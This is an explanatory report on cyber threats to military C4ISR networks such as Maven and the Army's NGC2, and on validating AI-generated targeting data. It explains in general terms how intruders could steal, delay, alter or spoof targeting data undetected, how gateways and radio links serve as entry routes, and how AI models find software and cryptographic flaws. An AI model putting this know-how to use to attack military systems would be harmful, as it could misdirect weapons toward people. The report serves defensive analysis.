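# Cyber threats to C4ISR systems and the checking of AI-derived targeting data

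## What is a C4ISR system, and where does AI enter targeting?

C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The term covers the networks of sensors, radios, computers and staff that a military uses to observe a battlefield and direct force on it. A C4ISR system combines drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals into a shared picture of who is where, and carries orders to the units that shoot. The United States began adding AI models to these systems in 2017, and in 2026 those models helped American commanders choose targets in a war with Iran.

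An intruder can steal, delay, block or change the data in such a system. Even without an intrusion, an AI model can misread a genuine image. Most of the detailed public evidence on both problems comes from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), its auditors, its contractors and the reporters who cover it. Far less is public about how other countries' systems work internally.

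### What the letters stand for

Command and control is primarily the authority of a designated commander to direct assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The other parts of C4ISR make this possible at a distance. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, sorts them by function: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance supply data, computers turn the data into information, and communications carry the commander's decisions to scattered units. DSIAC, a Pentagon information center, defines C4ISR to include procedures and techniques as well as hardware. The system therefore includes a clerk's habit of copying coordinates from one screen to another, as well as the satellite.

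British doctrine separates intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the last three terms in C4ISR, which people tend to run together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) defines surveillance as the systematic observation of places, persons or objects, and reconnaissance as a mission to obtain particular information about an enemy, the weather or the ground. Intelligence means both the disciplines that collect information and the analyzed result. For example, a camera that watches a road for a month does surveillance, and a drone sent to see whether a bridge still stands does reconnaissance. The judgment that a brigade is about to cross that bridge is intelligence.

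The same doctrine divides the work into five steps: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate. Someone assigns a sensor to a question, the sensor collects raw data, people or machines convert the data into a usable format, analysts interpret it, and the result goes to whoever needs it. The steps can overlap or run out of order. Most of the AI discussed below is used in the processing and exploiting steps, which used to occupy the most analysts.

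Rivals of the United States have studied C4ISR systems for decades. The Congressional Research Service describes a Chinese concept called "systems confrontation", in which a military wins by paralyzing its opponent's command and logistics without necessarily destroying its forces, and a Russian counterpart called "disorganization". Under both concepts, the C4ISR system is one of the main targets.

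### From retyping to shared data

For most of the history of American C4ISR, each military service bought its own networks, and Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or Air Force. This led to what the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" analysis in the large operations centers where staff combine information from different sources. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how data arrives from multiple systems on multiple displays and analysts enter it by hand into another system. They do this partly because the sources use different formats and partly because the data has different levels of classification.

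Retyping is slow and takes time from people trained to do other work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said 97 percent of the time went to gathering data and 3 percent to analyzing it, though this is one participant's estimate rather than a measurement. Retyping also keeps AI out, because a model cannot sort through data spread across a dozen separate machines.

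Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's plan for connecting systems, rather than a single product, so that data entered once is available to everyone entitled to see it. "Joint" refers to all the military services, "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and "combined" to allies, whom the Pentagon added in 2023 to the original 2019 version. The software would match targets with weapons, which officials have compared to the way Uber matches riders with drivers by distance and travel time.

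Speed is the usual argument for feeding every service's sensors into a single network, but resilience is another. The Congressional Research Service notes that an enemy could then no longer cripple a force by destroying one key sensor. It also records doubts about whether any network can reliably connect sensors to weapons under heavy jamming, and about who would hold authority over a decision that crosses services. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely view the early slogan, "every sensor-to-every shooter", as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress toward CJADC2, and that overly restrictive classification still kept data from being shared. Nobody the auditors spoke to knew of any office working on the classification problem.

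When systems share data, a false entry spreads as fast as a true one, a drawback that advocates of sharing tend to leave out. In the swivel-chair arrangement, a person handled every item that passed from one system to the next. That person made typing errors but could also notice that a report looked odd, and a false entry in one system did not spread by itself.

### The four layers of NGC2

The US Army is building its own network on the shared-data principle, and the design gives a fairly clear view of what such a system consists of. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, has four layers, which GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes. From the bottom up:

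- Transport moves information between users. It includes high-frequency radios, radios that link ground units with aircraft, and satellite links built to resist jamming.
- Infrastructure supplies storage and computing power, both through the cloud and on hardware that keeps working when a unit has no connection to the cloud.
- Data is the common source that feeds every application. AI and machine-learning services help share tactical information here.
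- Application is what soldiers see and use, including the common operating picture, the shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain from which commanders work.

An older Army system typically bundled all four for one purpose. Artillery, for example, had its own fire-control software, AFATDS. The US Army's *From Vietnam to the future* describes it as effective for decades, but with an architecture that limited its speed and its integration with newer technology. AFATDS's replacement connects to NGC2's application and data layers instead. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, an artillery officer in the prototype division expected this to let her unit test the whole digital chain from sensor to gun. Officials at a press briefing, quoted in the US Army's *Next Generation Command and Control*, said that tactical and administrative data had become "all just Army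 data", accessible at every echelon.

NGC2 is still new, and its early prototype had serious security flaws. The 4th Infantry Division has tested the full stack since 2025, while the 25th Infantry Division has tried a second software prototype on older hardware. In September 2026, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps at Fort Hood had become the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a consolidated fielding process. The next month, the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that it had neither a unit-by-unit schedule nor an estimate of the full cost.

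### One vehicle, from image to strike order

Suppose a drone films a vehicle parked under trees beside a road. Along with the video, it transmits its position, the angle of its camera and the time, which software uses to calculate where the vehicle is on the map. The transport layer carries all this to computers in the infrastructure layer. AI may not be involved yet, but the location already depends on several numbers that nobody will look at again.

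AI enters targeting through object detection. A computer-vision model trained on many labeled pictures searches each frame for shapes it recognizes, marks the vehicle and attaches a label such as "tank". The Army tried this with NGC2 in late 2025, during the Ivy Sting 2 exercise. Soldiers had spent the previous week training models to recognize "hulks", the old vehicles that artillery crews use for target practice. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told reporters, "Now it identifies that as a tank, which generates the fire mission" (Breaking Defense, 2025). A fire mission is a task for artillery to shoot at a target. Ellis doesn't mention the people involved between the labeling and the firing, but his account shows how short the path from detection to proposed strike has become.

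The vehicle has usually left other traces, perhaps a radar contact or a radio transmission from the same wood. Fusion means deciding which reports belong to the same object, and AI does part of this by comparing place, time and type. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI by type, reports that Palantir, the American data company behind much of this software, sells a platform that combines satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Matching reports correctly strengthens a weak detection, but if one vehicle's radio signal is attached to another vehicle's picture, the error looks like confirmation.

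The fused report appears on the common operating picture as a symbol at a set of coordinates. A commander fifty miles away sees the symbol for an enemy tank without the eleven blurred frames and radio bearing behind it. Large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, can condense this information further. They draft briefings, answer an analyst's questions in plain English, and search thousands of detections for patterns over time. A busy officer often reads only the model's summary, and so misses anything it omits unless someone checks the underlying reports.

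Next, a person or a program has to propose the vehicle as a target and set its priority. The Pentagon's definition of targeting includes selecting and prioritizing targets, and software can now recommend both. Wood and colleagues treat target nomination separately from intelligence processing because, they argue, each raises its own problems and a criticism of one system will not always apply to another. Under American doctrine, human staff vet the information about the target at this stage and then validate the target itself.

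AI's last contribution is a set of strike options. For a chosen target, software ranks the aircraft and guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one and issues the order, which goes back down through the layers to a crew. The sensors then collect data on the result.

A model's output can therefore be wrong at five separate stages (detection, fusion, summary, nomination and strike options), and an error at an early stage carries into all the later ones. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a study of how language models choose targets in simulated crises, distinguishes systems that improve a commander's awareness from systems that reshape the decision by proposing courses of action. The distinction is useful, but Ivy Sting 2 suggests that it is not always clear, because a detector that generates a fire mission is already partly proposing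 a course of action.

### What Maven does and who uses it

The Maven Smart System is the most widely used American software of this kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterward. Strictly, "Maven" is the wider program, which also produces the detection models, and the Maven Smart System is the platform where people see and use the models' output.

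*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of the platform and draws on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven puts intelligence on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources. Vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and the platform marks them with a yellow box. On the same screen, a user can confirm or reject the label, select the target, compare the available weapons, order the strike and watch the result. Pentagon officials say this work once took "eight or nine systems", or "six, eight, ten" in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In Europe, a platform based on Maven is replacing the older common operating picture altogether, according to the Pentagon AI chief's congressional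 testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026).

Maven later added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's software. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) cites sources who said Claude sifted data during the Iran war to flag potential targets for commanders. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, labeled the company a supply-chain risk and required vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS could not say which company's model would replace Claude in Maven.

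Use of Maven has grown quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by that September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). By March 2026, every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, had it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). That month the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formal acquisition program with stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). NATO allies also use it, and Poland signed its own contract in November (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven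 to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

Most of the figures on Maven's performance measure volume. CSIS credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war, and Stanley with helping them strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, although an exercise is less demanding than an invasion. None of these figures measures how many targets were correctly identified. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigor, but it gives no error rates to support this.

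Pentagon leaders insist that people still make the decisions. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says AI may support the chain of steps that ends in a strike but should not control it. Having a person give the order does not ensure that the person has good information.

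### What security protects

Security engineers try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered the data or software without authority. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

Losing confidentiality, availability or integrity would each affect a strike on the vehicle under the trees differently. If an enemy reads the common operating picture, confidentiality is lost, and the crew drives away before the shells land. Jamming the link or shutting down a server removes availability, which the commander notices because the screen freezes or goes blank. Missiles can knock out servers as well as malware can. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. If the enemy changes the coordinates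 or the label, the data loses its integrity but the screen looks normal, so this kind of attack is the most likely to end with a weapon hitting the wrong place.

The Pentagon's main technical response to intruders is zero trust, a design that assumes they are already inside the network and checks every request for access. This helps keep data secret, unaltered and available. But a system that meets all three conditions can still display a school bus as a missile launcher if its AI model misidentifies the bus. Security does not cover such errors, and the checks that do are often called "validation".

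### Three meanings of "validation"

Military writing uses this word for three different activities, sometimes within the same discussion.

Data validation means checking whether data is authentic, current, accurate and fit for the decision at hand. An analyst who confirms that Maven's yellow box contains a truck does a small part of this. CSIS calls the analyst's check "human validation" of AI labels, but it does not necessarily cover the age of the image or the coordinates.

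Target validation is a formal step in American doctrine. Intelligence staff first vet a proposed target by judging whether the information about it is accurate. Validation then determines whether the target may lawfully be struck and whether striking it serves the commander's aims, so a target can fail validation even if all the information about it is correct.

System testing, which testers often also call validation, evaluates a whole AI system before or during use. According to an Army evaluation cited by GAO, an Ivy Sting exercise in early 2026 "validated key capabilities" of NGC2. This means that the equipment performed in the test, but it is not evidence about any particular target. Test results can also become outdated. The US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes plans for soldiers to fine-tune models in the field, which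 would make them slightly different from the models that passed testing.

The hulks in Ivy Sting 2 show that the three are distinct. Soldiers trained a model to label a wreck as a tank, and it did, so the test of the system was a success. In a war, the same label on the same wreck could come with a fresh image and exact coordinates, and an analyst glancing at the box might well agree that it held a tank. But the vehicle would already be out of action, and firing on it would waste a shell.

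## How can a cyber attack change what commanders see?

An intruder in a C4ISR system can copy, block, delay or alter the picture that commanders work from. Delayed reports all arrive intact, but some are wrong by the time anyone reads them, so delay doesn't fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### What staff would notice

Spying doesn't change what commanders see on the screen, so the staff may first suspect it when several targets in a row leave just before a strike. Network defenders are more likely than operators to detect it, because copied data has to leave the network and an unusual flow to an unfamiliar address can reveal the intruder.

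Blocking is usually obvious, and the staff switch to a backup such as voice radio, even if they can't yet tell whether the cause is an attack, a failed server or a cut cable. Partial blocking is harder to spot. If one sensor out of forty stops reporting, the map may show the valley it covers as empty, whether or not anyone is there. Displaying when each sensor last reported helps staff notice the gap.

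If a cyber attack delays the picture commanders see, the picture still moves, so it looks normal. Staff would notice the lag only by comparing it with a faster source, such as a radio report from a soldier who can see the same area.

Alteration is the hardest to detect of the attacks that damage the commanders' picture. The false report arrives on time, in the right format and with a plausible value, and no data goes missing. An intruder can move a target's recorded position by changing a few digits, which creates far less suspicious traffic than copying a whole map. Genuine reports also contain many errors, so an analyst who notices an odd position can easily explain it as an honest mistake. To confirm the position, staff need a second observation that the intruder couldn't have altered, and a headquarters striking hundreds of targets a day will struggle to get one for each.

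AI gives intruders some new ways to produce these effects. A review from the US government's Sandia laboratories, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), lists slowing a model down, flooding its output with false positives and degrading its accuracy. For example, a detector that marks 500 vehicles where there are 20 hides the real ones among false ones. Smith and Ingram also argue that someone who already has access to the computers will often find it more practical to attack the system around a model than to craft the mathematically disguised inputs that academics study.

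### A 60-second delay

If an intruder delays each report of a truck's position by 60 seconds, a truck driving at 15 meters per second (54 kilometers per hour) will have traveled another 15 × 60 = 900 meters by the time a report reaches the map. If the truck could have turned in any direction after the sensor detected it, it may be anywhere within 900 meters of the reported position, an area of about 2.5 square kilometers.

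The harm from a delayed report depends on its timestamp. If the timestamp gives the true time of observation, software can mark the symbol as a minute old or estimate how far the truck has since moved along the road. If the system stamps reports when they arrive, or the intruder changes the timestamp, the old position looks current.

Delaying one sensor's reports can also make one moving truck appear as two. If a radar reports immediately and a drone's report arrives a minute late with a fresh time stamp, the fusion software receives two positions 900 meters apart and may record two vehicles. Delaying every sensor equally keeps the positions consistent, so staff are less likely to notice the delay. A parked vehicle, such as the one under the trees in the earlier example, is not affected by this kind of error until it moves.

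### One record, many screens

Altering data does the most damage when many applications share it. Suppose a record in a shared data layer lists a parked vehicle as a hostile tank, and an intruder changes its coordinates to a spot 400 meters away. That one change gives the wrong location to all eight applications that read the record, including the map, the fire-control software, the tool that ranks available weapons and the language model that drafts the evening briefing.

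The eight applications also show the same coordinates. An officer who compares the map with the fire-control screen may take the match as confirmation, although both came from the same record. A useful check compares the coordinates with the original drone frame, or with a sensor report that reached the headquarters by another path.

Once someone corrects a position in the record, every application that reads the record live shows the correction, just as it showed the error. But the correction doesn't reach a unit that has lost its connection, officers who have already read a briefing with the wrong position, or a gun crew that already has its fire mission, so somebody has to work out who used the record while it was wrong.

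The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports on its cyber tests each year in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. The fiscal year 2023 edition warned that the security of one command's data depends on every other organization that shares it. It advised commanders to understand the risks of data-sharing plans, including CJADC2.

### How intruders get in

An intruder with a stolen account may not need a software flaw, because the system lets them do whatever the analyst who owns the account is allowed to do. Requiring a second proof of identity besides a password makes accounts harder to steal. The fiscal year 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that testers still found shortfalls in these checks and in the management of accounts with special privileges.

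Attackers can reach many customers at once through a supplier, and military systems are exposed because they contain a lot of commercial and open-source code. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. The package collected usernames and files from the computers that installed it. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The companies that host military data are suppliers too, and DOT&E complained that limited access to commercial clouds had kept the Pentagon from independently testing their security.

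An attacker can gain physical access through a captured radio, a tablet left logged in, or a maintenance laptop plugged into a vehicle. Inside a vehicle, ship or aircraft, sensors and controls exchange messages over shared wiring called a data bus. Many buses follow designs from the 1970s, when engineers assumed that any device connected to the bus was authorized to be there.

Radio links are a less familiar route for cyberattacks. A receiver turns radio waves into data that software then processes, so a flaw in that software may let a transmission interfere with the computer behind the antenna. A system with no internet connection can therefore be open to attack from outside. DOT&E calls these attacks radio-frequency-enabled cyberattacks, and its testers found that even relatively simple ones disrupted missions.

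The last route runs through gateways between networks at different levels of secrecy, which the Pentagon calls cross-domain solutions. Drone video may begin on a less secret network and cross to the more secret one where the targeting staff work. A gateway typically checks that data has a permitted format and contents, and a false report in the right format passes both checks. An intruder who controls the gateway could also leak secrets to the less secret network. DOT&E put these gateways under its own oversight in fiscal year 2023 to make sure they were tested rigorously.

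### Jamming and false navigation signals

Jamming means transmitting enough radio noise that a receiver can't pick out the intended signal. It doesn't require entering a computer or having a password, and the link normally recovers when the noise stops or the receiver moves out of range. A cyber attack works through software or accounts, can start from another continent and may persist until someone removes it.

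In spoofing, an attacker sends false navigation signals that imitate those from satellites, so that a receiver calculates the wrong position or time. The attacker hasn't broken into the receiver, and its software works as designed. If a drone's calculated position is 200 meters too far east, it will place every vehicle it films about 200 meters too far east. The distances between the vehicles will still be right, so the pattern on the map will look sensible.

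The distinction between cyber attack and electronic warfare matters less to a commander than to an engineer. Jamming and a server attack both make information unavailable, while spoofing and an altered record both put a symbol in the wrong place. False satellite time can make reports look older or newer than they are, as the delay attack does. Radio-borne cyberattacks fit both categories because they travel like jamming but act on software. An enemy can also combine methods, for instance by jamming a main link to push users onto a backup that the enemy already reads. DOT&E included combined cyber and electronic warfare attacks in its 2022 assessments. It observed that the Pentagon's cyber strategies concentrated on ordinary computer networks, which left radio-borne attacks and attacks on vehicle buses poorly covered.

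### What each defense prevents

| Defense | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Someone who intercepts a message can't read it. | An intruder on a logged-in computer sees the data after decryption. |
| Digital signature | Nobody can change a signed message unnoticed, or forge one without the sender's secret key. | The sender may be mistaken or deceived. |
| Access control | Users can't read or change data beyond their permissions. | A thief inherits all the permissions of a stolen account. |
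| Logging | It doesn't stop an attack, but prevents an intruder from acting without leaving a record. | Nobody may read the log, or the intruder may be able to edit it. |
| Zero trust | An intruder who gets past the outer defenses can't move around freely. | A request that fits an account's permissions and usual behavior may pass. |

None of these stops a jammer.

Zero trust is a way of combining the other defenses. It checks the person, the device and the permission again for each request, whereas an older network might check users once when they connect and then largely trust them. It also divides the network into small segments, so that one stolen account gives access to only a few of them. Analysts who only need to read target records should not be able to edit them. These measures would make the record in the example harder to alter, though an intruder with an editor's account could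 still do it.

DOT&E says a complete zero-trust design includes continuous identity checks, small network segments, encryption, protection of individual devices, automation, analysis of activity and thorough auditing. As of fiscal year 2023, it had not seen one anywhere in the Pentagon and expected full implementation to take several more years. That assessment is now old, but it also found that even partial adoption had helped. In the 2022 edition of its report, DOT&E stressed that the design also depends on trained defenders, whom many critical missions lacked.

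### Why a signed report can be false

A digital signature is a long number that the sender's device calculates from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the message, and changing even one digit of a coordinate in the message makes the check fail. If the check succeeds, the recipient knows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message.

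The check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, with no information about the road or the vehicle. In the spoofing example, the drone calculates a position 200 meters off and signs its report. The report reaches headquarters unaltered, and the check succeeds because the drone did send those coordinates.

A signed report can still mislead commanders. A model may label a bus as a launcher, or an intruder in the drone's computer may change the data before it is signed. Someone who steals the signing key can sign false reports. An attacker can also record a genuine report and resend it the next day, unless the signature covers the time and the receiving software rejects old messages.

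The same limit applies to the AI models. Smith and Ingram recommend signatures or checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file, to confirm that a model is authentic. These checks can detect a swapped file, but a model that passes them may still have been trained on bad data.

### AI and the search for software flaws

Many of these defenses are software, and software contains flaws. Until recently, finding a serious one usually took an expert. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, November 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience spent six hours with two free AI models and found a critical flaw in an add-on used by more than 40,000 websites.

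*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one public counter had recorded 97,664 newly disclosed flaws for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to the use of AI to find flaws. VulnCheck also found that attackers still exploited only about 1.4 percent of flaws, but because the total has doubled, the same share means about twice as many exploited flaws.

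Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise found that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google counts far fewer exploited flaws, but its count also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Flaws that AI discovers are also more likely to let an attacker run code on a remote machine (Kovacs, 2026, in *Google*), and the attacker may then be able to spy on the system or block, delay or alter its data.

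Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published fixes. A fix shows what was wrong with the old version, so attackers can use it against computers that haven't installed it. Armies are particularly exposed because they have radios and vehicles that they can't update quickly or at all. Rushed fixes can also cause outages. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in one week of November at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, and cites reporting that suggested rushed fixes were to blame. A headquarters that loses its map to a bad update has lost availability, even though no enemy attacked it.

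Classified networks have flaws of this kind too. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that, in a test, Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours (Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's claim is weaker, because finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean the model could exploit it in that time. Neither said whether any of the systems carried targeting data.

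Defenders have the same tools. OpenAI said that one of its models had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on much of the world's server hardware (Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). But a clean scan by one model is weak evidence that software is safe. The security vendor Echo ran two American models and a Chinese one on the same code and ended up with 121 distinct potential flaws. All three models found just one of these, and 100 others were each found by only one model (Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). An attacker who uses a different model from the defender's may well find a flaw the defender missed.

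### Cryptography and military links

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

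More serious news came on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. They said the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* defines "post-quantum" methods as those designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

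The companies' statement doesn't mention military links or name the affected algorithms, so it is not evidence that anyone can read tactical radio traffic or forge an order, but it doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't specify whether the weaknesses affect encryption, which would expose data, or signatures, which could let an intruder pass off false data as genuine.

The NSA and two other US agencies said on December 2 that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in use but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Its guidance lists several algorithms to remove but doesn't describe them as broken, and the rules for national security systems don't permit any of them anyway. The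 guidance also accepts a larger version of RSA, a long-established method, as a stopgap, which suggests the NSA doesn't think an enemy can already break it. Outside experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence AI had broken modern encryption, but they spoke two days before the companies confirmed their findings.

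Militaries still have reasons to move quickly to quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A truck's position will be worthless by then, but an informant's identity or a sensor's abilities may stay valuable for years. Contractors and commercial clouds that handle military data may also rely on ordinary internet cryptography. Equipment lasts a long time, which is one reason new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027.

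The replacement algorithms are also open to doubt. In separate research, Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards at the center of the government's new suite. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company found no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. In its advisory, the NSA therefore treats the ability to replace an algorithm as at least as important as its strength, and tells owners to identify equipment they can't update. If an algorithm is broken, a radio that has it fixed in hardware may need to be replaced.

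## How exposed are these systems in tests and in war?

Pentagon testers have repeatedly broken into American military systems, often with simple tools and without the operators noticing. There is less public evidence from wars. In several, attackers have read, blocked and disrupted military data, but nobody has publicly shown that altered data sent a weapon to the wrong target.

### What testers found before 2018

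The most detailed public account of these tests, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, dates back to 2018. It draws on reports of tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on major weapons programs, which include radios and satellites as well as aircraft and ships. Nearly all the programs had flaws that an attacker could have used to compromise their missions.

Two testers needed an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several teams found default passwords that anyone could look up online. One test official told GAO that these times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can work on a system for months or years.

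Once inside, one team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Several teams could copy, change or delete data in American military systems using fairly simple tools. GAO did not name the systems, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the data concerned targets.

Operators often failed to notice the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". A third team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators didn't suspect one because the system often crashed for no clear reason. In another test the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the staff had learned to ignore it. Several systems had logged everything the testers did, but the operators hadn't read the logs.

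Some programs had also left known flaws unfixed. One program had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of the system. The program's officials said they had a solution but hadn't put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor error.

Some program officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received design information that an enemy wouldn't have. Test organizations and the NSA replied that enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money. The second argument seems stronger, because most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. In another test, the team couldn't attack the contractor's network, although the weapon system depended on it. Most teams also imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, so the tests probably missed many flaws.

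Still, the audit can't show how secure American systems are today. The systems were still in development, and their builders could fix the flaws before any unit received them. GAO also expected the results to reflect mostly the Pentagon's cybersecurity policies from before its recent reforms, because weapons take years to develop. Even so, some programs did better than others, and one kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access.

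### Tests in fiscal year 2025

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still attacks the US military's own networks every year to test them. It reports that its Cyber Assessment Program supported more than 70 events in fiscal year 2025 (the events it lists total 72). In 16, assessors studied how cyber attacks affected missions during exercises. Nine were physical break-in tests, in which teams found weaknesses at several facilities that would have let an intruder reach the networks inside.

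The office's main public finding is that links between systems and networks increase the risk from local weaknesses. Its red teams, the testers who play the attacker, used access to networks at commands around the world to target activity in other regions, and an intruder could do the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten networks each hold a tenth of the data and each have an independent 5 percent chance of a break-in during a given month. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. An intruder who gets into one network can see a tenth of the data if the networks are separate, but all of it if they are linked and trust each other. Zero trust is meant to keep the intruder in the first network.

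Six of the year's assessments covered the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data among the US military services and is a priority for the command responsible for the Pacific. This role makes it one of the most relevant systems to the risk of false targets. DOT&E writes that the assessments have strengthened the network's security, but its public report does not describe the flaws or list those that remain.

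DOT&E gives its results to the owners of each network and publishes only general observations. Outsiders don't learn how many attacks succeeded, how long the intruders stayed or whether the owners fixed the flaws, so they can't tell whether security is better than it was in 2018. DOT&E also reserved further findings on missile defense, including its command network, for a classified report, and GAO gave Congress a classified briefing along with its 2018 audit. Classification keeps useful information from attackers, but it hides good results as well as bad ones, so the public reports don't necessarily make the systems look safer than they are.

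Sometimes there are few results to withhold because the tests haven't taken place. For example, DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the architecture US Cyber Command uses for its own operations could withstand a cyber attack.

The fiscal 2025 report contains some encouraging results. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, and US Strategic Command got better at combining warnings from separate nuclear command networks. But the assessors still found gaps in how commands report incidents, share intelligence about intruders and send specialist teams to help.

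### The NGC2 memo

NGC2, the Army's new shared-data network, is a rare case where outsiders know the specific complaints. In an internal memo on the early prototype, signed on September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." He added that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure.

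BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report, lists his main complaints:

- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did with sensitive information.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed for security.
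- One of these applications had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Missing access controls and missing logs are worse in combination, because one stolen account then exposes everything and investigators can't work out what the thief looked at. The raw counts are less informative, because a code scanner can flag hundreds of harmless weaknesses and nobody had yet assessed the 200 items Chiulli reported.

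He also suggested a cause, writing that there seemed to be a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Anduril, the defense company leading the prototype, had boasted that it had a version working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

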